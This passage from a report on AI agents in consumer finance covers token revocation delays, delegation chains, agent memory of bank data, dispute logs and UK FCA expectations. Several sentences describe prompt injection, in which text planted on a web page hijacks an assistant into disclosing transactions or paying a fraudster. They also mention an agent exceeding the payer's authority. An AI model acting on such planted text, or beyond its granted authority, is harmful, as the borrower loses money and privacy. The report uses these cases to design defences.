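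| Reversal of completed acts | The valuer refunds the fee and the lender cancels the application | Whoever received the payment or application |

Consent frameworks mostly let users revoke access without the operator's help. The access dashboards of UK open banking, for instance, let a customer close the connection at the bank.

Stopping work in progress is harder because an agent may have prepared an action before the revocation. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may still be queued after its approval is withdrawn, and that a helper can carry on after the agent that started it has changed plans. If the borrower revokes access at seven but her assistant has already scheduled an e-mail for eight, the mail service needs to check the permission again at eight. A sudden stop can also leave a task half done, for example with a valuation booked but not paid for. The operator should therefore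 be able to cancel the booking after a revocation, using a permission that allows only cancellations.

Revoking a permission does not reliably reverse a completed act, so the borrower would have to rely on a refund or on the rules for payment liability.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Even ending future access can take a while. Suppose the assistant receives a token valid for an hour, and the borrower revokes permission just after it arrives. If the account service checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired, an assistant that calls the service once a second can make 3,600 more calls.

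An assistant can make fewer calls after its permission is revoked if the token has a shorter life or if the service regularly checks with the authorization server that the token is still active. If the assistant makes *r* calls a second, the token has *T* seconds left and the service checks its status every *c* seconds, the assistant can make at most *r × min(T, c)* further calls.

| How the account service checks | Further calls at one a second |
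|---|---|
| Expiry only, with a one-hour token | 3,600 |
| Expiry only, with a five-minute token | 300 |
| Status every 30 seconds | 30 |
| Status at every call | 0 |

Checking the token's status at every call would add 3,600 queries an hour for this one agent. If the authorization server failed, the bank would have to refuse every agent or accept tokens it could not check. A bank could reasonably check the status for every payment and allow a short delay before a revocation takes effect for balance requests.

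The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm when the agent is reading data. One call may return all six months of statements, so reducing 3,600 calls to 30 would do little to keep the statements private. The reduction would matter much more if each call made a payment.

### Revoking a chain

Revoking the assistant's token does not necessarily stop the helper, which may keep its access until its own token expires. Token Exchange treats an exchange as a single event and does not require the new token to stop working when someone revokes the old one.

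The delay can grow if another company's authorization server handles the exchange. If that server checks only expiry, the assistant could present its revoked token in the last second of the hour and get the helper a new one that lasts another hour. Together, the two agents could make almost 7,200 calls after the borrower revoked permission. To prevent this, the server should confirm that the old token is still active before exchanging it, and the new token should expire no later than the old one.

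In Ibrahim and Li's graph, if Alice removes her link to Planner, DocReader fails its next check unless another valid chain leads to it. An administrator can also end DocReader's session, which cuts off its access without changing any delegation. Revocation is fast because the system checks the graph at every request, so its speed depends on every request going through that check.

Shared agents complicate revocation. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes individual links but lets an agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of permission remains. If the borrower and her husband both let the same helper read their joint account, her revocation would not cancel his permission. That seems right, since each made their own choice. But if she had used the helper through two of her own assistants, disconnecting one would leave the other chain intact, and she might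 wrongly think the helper had lost access. A dashboard should show her the remaining chain and offer to cut it too.

### Bank data in an agent's memory

FDX describes a customer who revokes an app's access after its agent has stored six months of her transactions in a persistent memory. The memory is a vector store, a database that represents pieces of text as lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. The bank refuses the app's further requests, but the agent can still draw on her spending patterns whenever she asks a question.

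Revoking permission has never automatically deleted data, and FDX points out that customers may not want it to. Someone who disconnects her bank from a payments app probably does not expect the app to forget her account number. But with an agent, it is harder to say what counts as her bank data. The agent may have combined her statements with things she told it to conclude that she can afford 40,000 rupees a month, and deleting the statements would not delete that conclusion.

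An operator could make deletion easier by labelling every memory entry with the consent covering its data. When the borrower asked for deletion, software could find everything with that label, including summaries, and use the remaining data to rebuild any summaries that also drew on other sources. It could not remove her transactions this way from a model already trained on them, so it is safer to keep the data out of training unless she has separately agreed to that use.

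The data-life field in India's consent artefact limits how long a recipient may use the statements it receives, but the recipient has to apply that limit to its own memory stores. FDX has not historically written standards for retention or deletion, and it has not yet decided whether agents need them or whether contracts and regulation should cover this.

Memory also weakens the security benefit of revocation. If a web page hijacks the assistant a week after the borrower disconnects her bank, the assistant can still disclose the transactions it remembers, and the bank's log will not record the disclosure. When she disconnects, the app should therefore ask whether she also wants to delete the data.

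### Logs of consent and logs of action

A consent log records what people approved, refused and withdrew, and an action log records what software then did. Suppose the borrower's consent log shows that on December 7 she approved payments of up to 5,000 rupees in total, and her bank's action log shows a payment of 4,900 rupees at 2:14 the next morning. Together, the logs show that the payment was within the limit, but not which agent made it or whether she had asked for anything that required it.

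Four facts would settle most of the dispute: who approved the permission, which agent acted, under which permission, and on what instruction. According to Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK's payment rules would make it necessary to work out whether the agent had exceeded the payer's authority before deciding who was liable. If the record of that authority contains only an amount, it can't show whether the agent paid the right person.

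The records already in use supply some of these facts:

| What a dispute needs | OAuth | UK open banking | Account Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved | The authorization server knows who logged in, but OAuth sets no format for the record | The bank's consent record, which the customer approved after logging in | The artefact names the customer and carries the aggregator's signature |
| Which agent acted | The application; also the agent if the server includes `act` | The registered company only | The data user only |
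| Under which permission | The token's scopes, if the service logs them with each call | The consent record tied to the token | The artefact, with a notice each time someone uses it |
| On what instruction | Nothing | Nothing | A purpose code and text, but not what the customer told her assistant |

The Account Aggregator record is the strongest of the three because anyone with a copy can check its terms and the system requires a notice of each use. It does not cover actions taken after the data reaches the lender. None of the three reliably identifies an individual agent, and the missing instruction is a problem for all of them.

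FDX's respondents pointed to the same gap when they asked how to record or transmit the mandate that a consumer gives an agent. The simplest improvement would be to give each instruction and each permission an identifier and include both identifiers in every later log entry. The borrower's bank could then connect the payment to her approval, and the agent operator could connect it to the task she set. The mission records in AAuth and Mission-Bound OAuth would supply part of this.

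Banks would also find such records useful before a dispute arises. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests using the user's original instruction, the agent's identity token and its transaction history in fraud checks, so that a bank can tell an authorized agent from a thief. These signals are reliable only if they come from a source other than the agent, because an attacker may have hijacked it.

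Resolving a later dispute over access requires a dated record of every permission change as well as a graph of current permissions. Ibrahim and Li's system can tell an auditor which agents have access to a patient's records today, but it can establish who had access last March only if it has kept that record. Ibrahim and Li require both a live view and a faithful history because, they argue, nobody can prevent all misuse by agents.

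The hardest evidence to preserve is what the assistant read. If text planted on the lender's web page led the assistant to pay a fraudster, that page is the main proof, but its owner may soon change it. The operator could keep a copy of everything the assistant reads, but that log would include bank statements the borrower might later ask the operator to delete. Instead, the operator could keep the full text of public web pages and only a hash of the borrower's private documents. If she later produced a copy of a document, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the assistant had read.

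### What UK regulators expect

The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has started asking companies for much of this information. *The Mills Review*, a July report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, warned that as consumers and firms delegate more to AI, the risks spread from single firms to the whole system. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the review recommended work on trust, permissions, authentication, data access and consumer control. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the review treated agents in finance as a major development for 2030 and beyond.

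The FCA moved sooner than that date might suggest. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out plans for a framework in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). PYMNTS lists agents' identity and delegated authority among the framework's subjects. These closely match the entries missing from today's records, since a bank needs to know which agent is acting and what its customer allowed.

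On November 24 the regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI system. At the third hop, a regulated app that sends a customer's transactions to an outside model therefore cannot pass its own duties to the model provider.

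Firms must also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. The FCA wants firms to be able to recognise an agent, find out what the customer has consented to and how far the agent's authority extends, and help the customer when something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. These expectations cover, at least in part, three of the four facts needed to resolve a dispute. Albu mentions no expectation that firms keep the customer's original instruction, and no common format that would let one firm read another's records.

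An agent operator may need the FCA's authorisation if its product makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Authorisation would give the borrower's bank a named company to hold responsible, as registration already does in open banking.

The FCA and three other regulators, working together through the DRCF, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on October 30. Their joint letter to ministers on November 16 explained what they expect of the firms that sell these agents. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, similarly argues that agent payments need new law less than they need technical ways to apply established principles, including verifiable identity, delegated authority and auditable records.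 GLEIF has an interest in identity systems, but the gaps in existing records support its argument. The law already covers whether an agent exceeded its authority, but banks often lack the records to show whether it did. The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers, where they could agree on what those records should contain.
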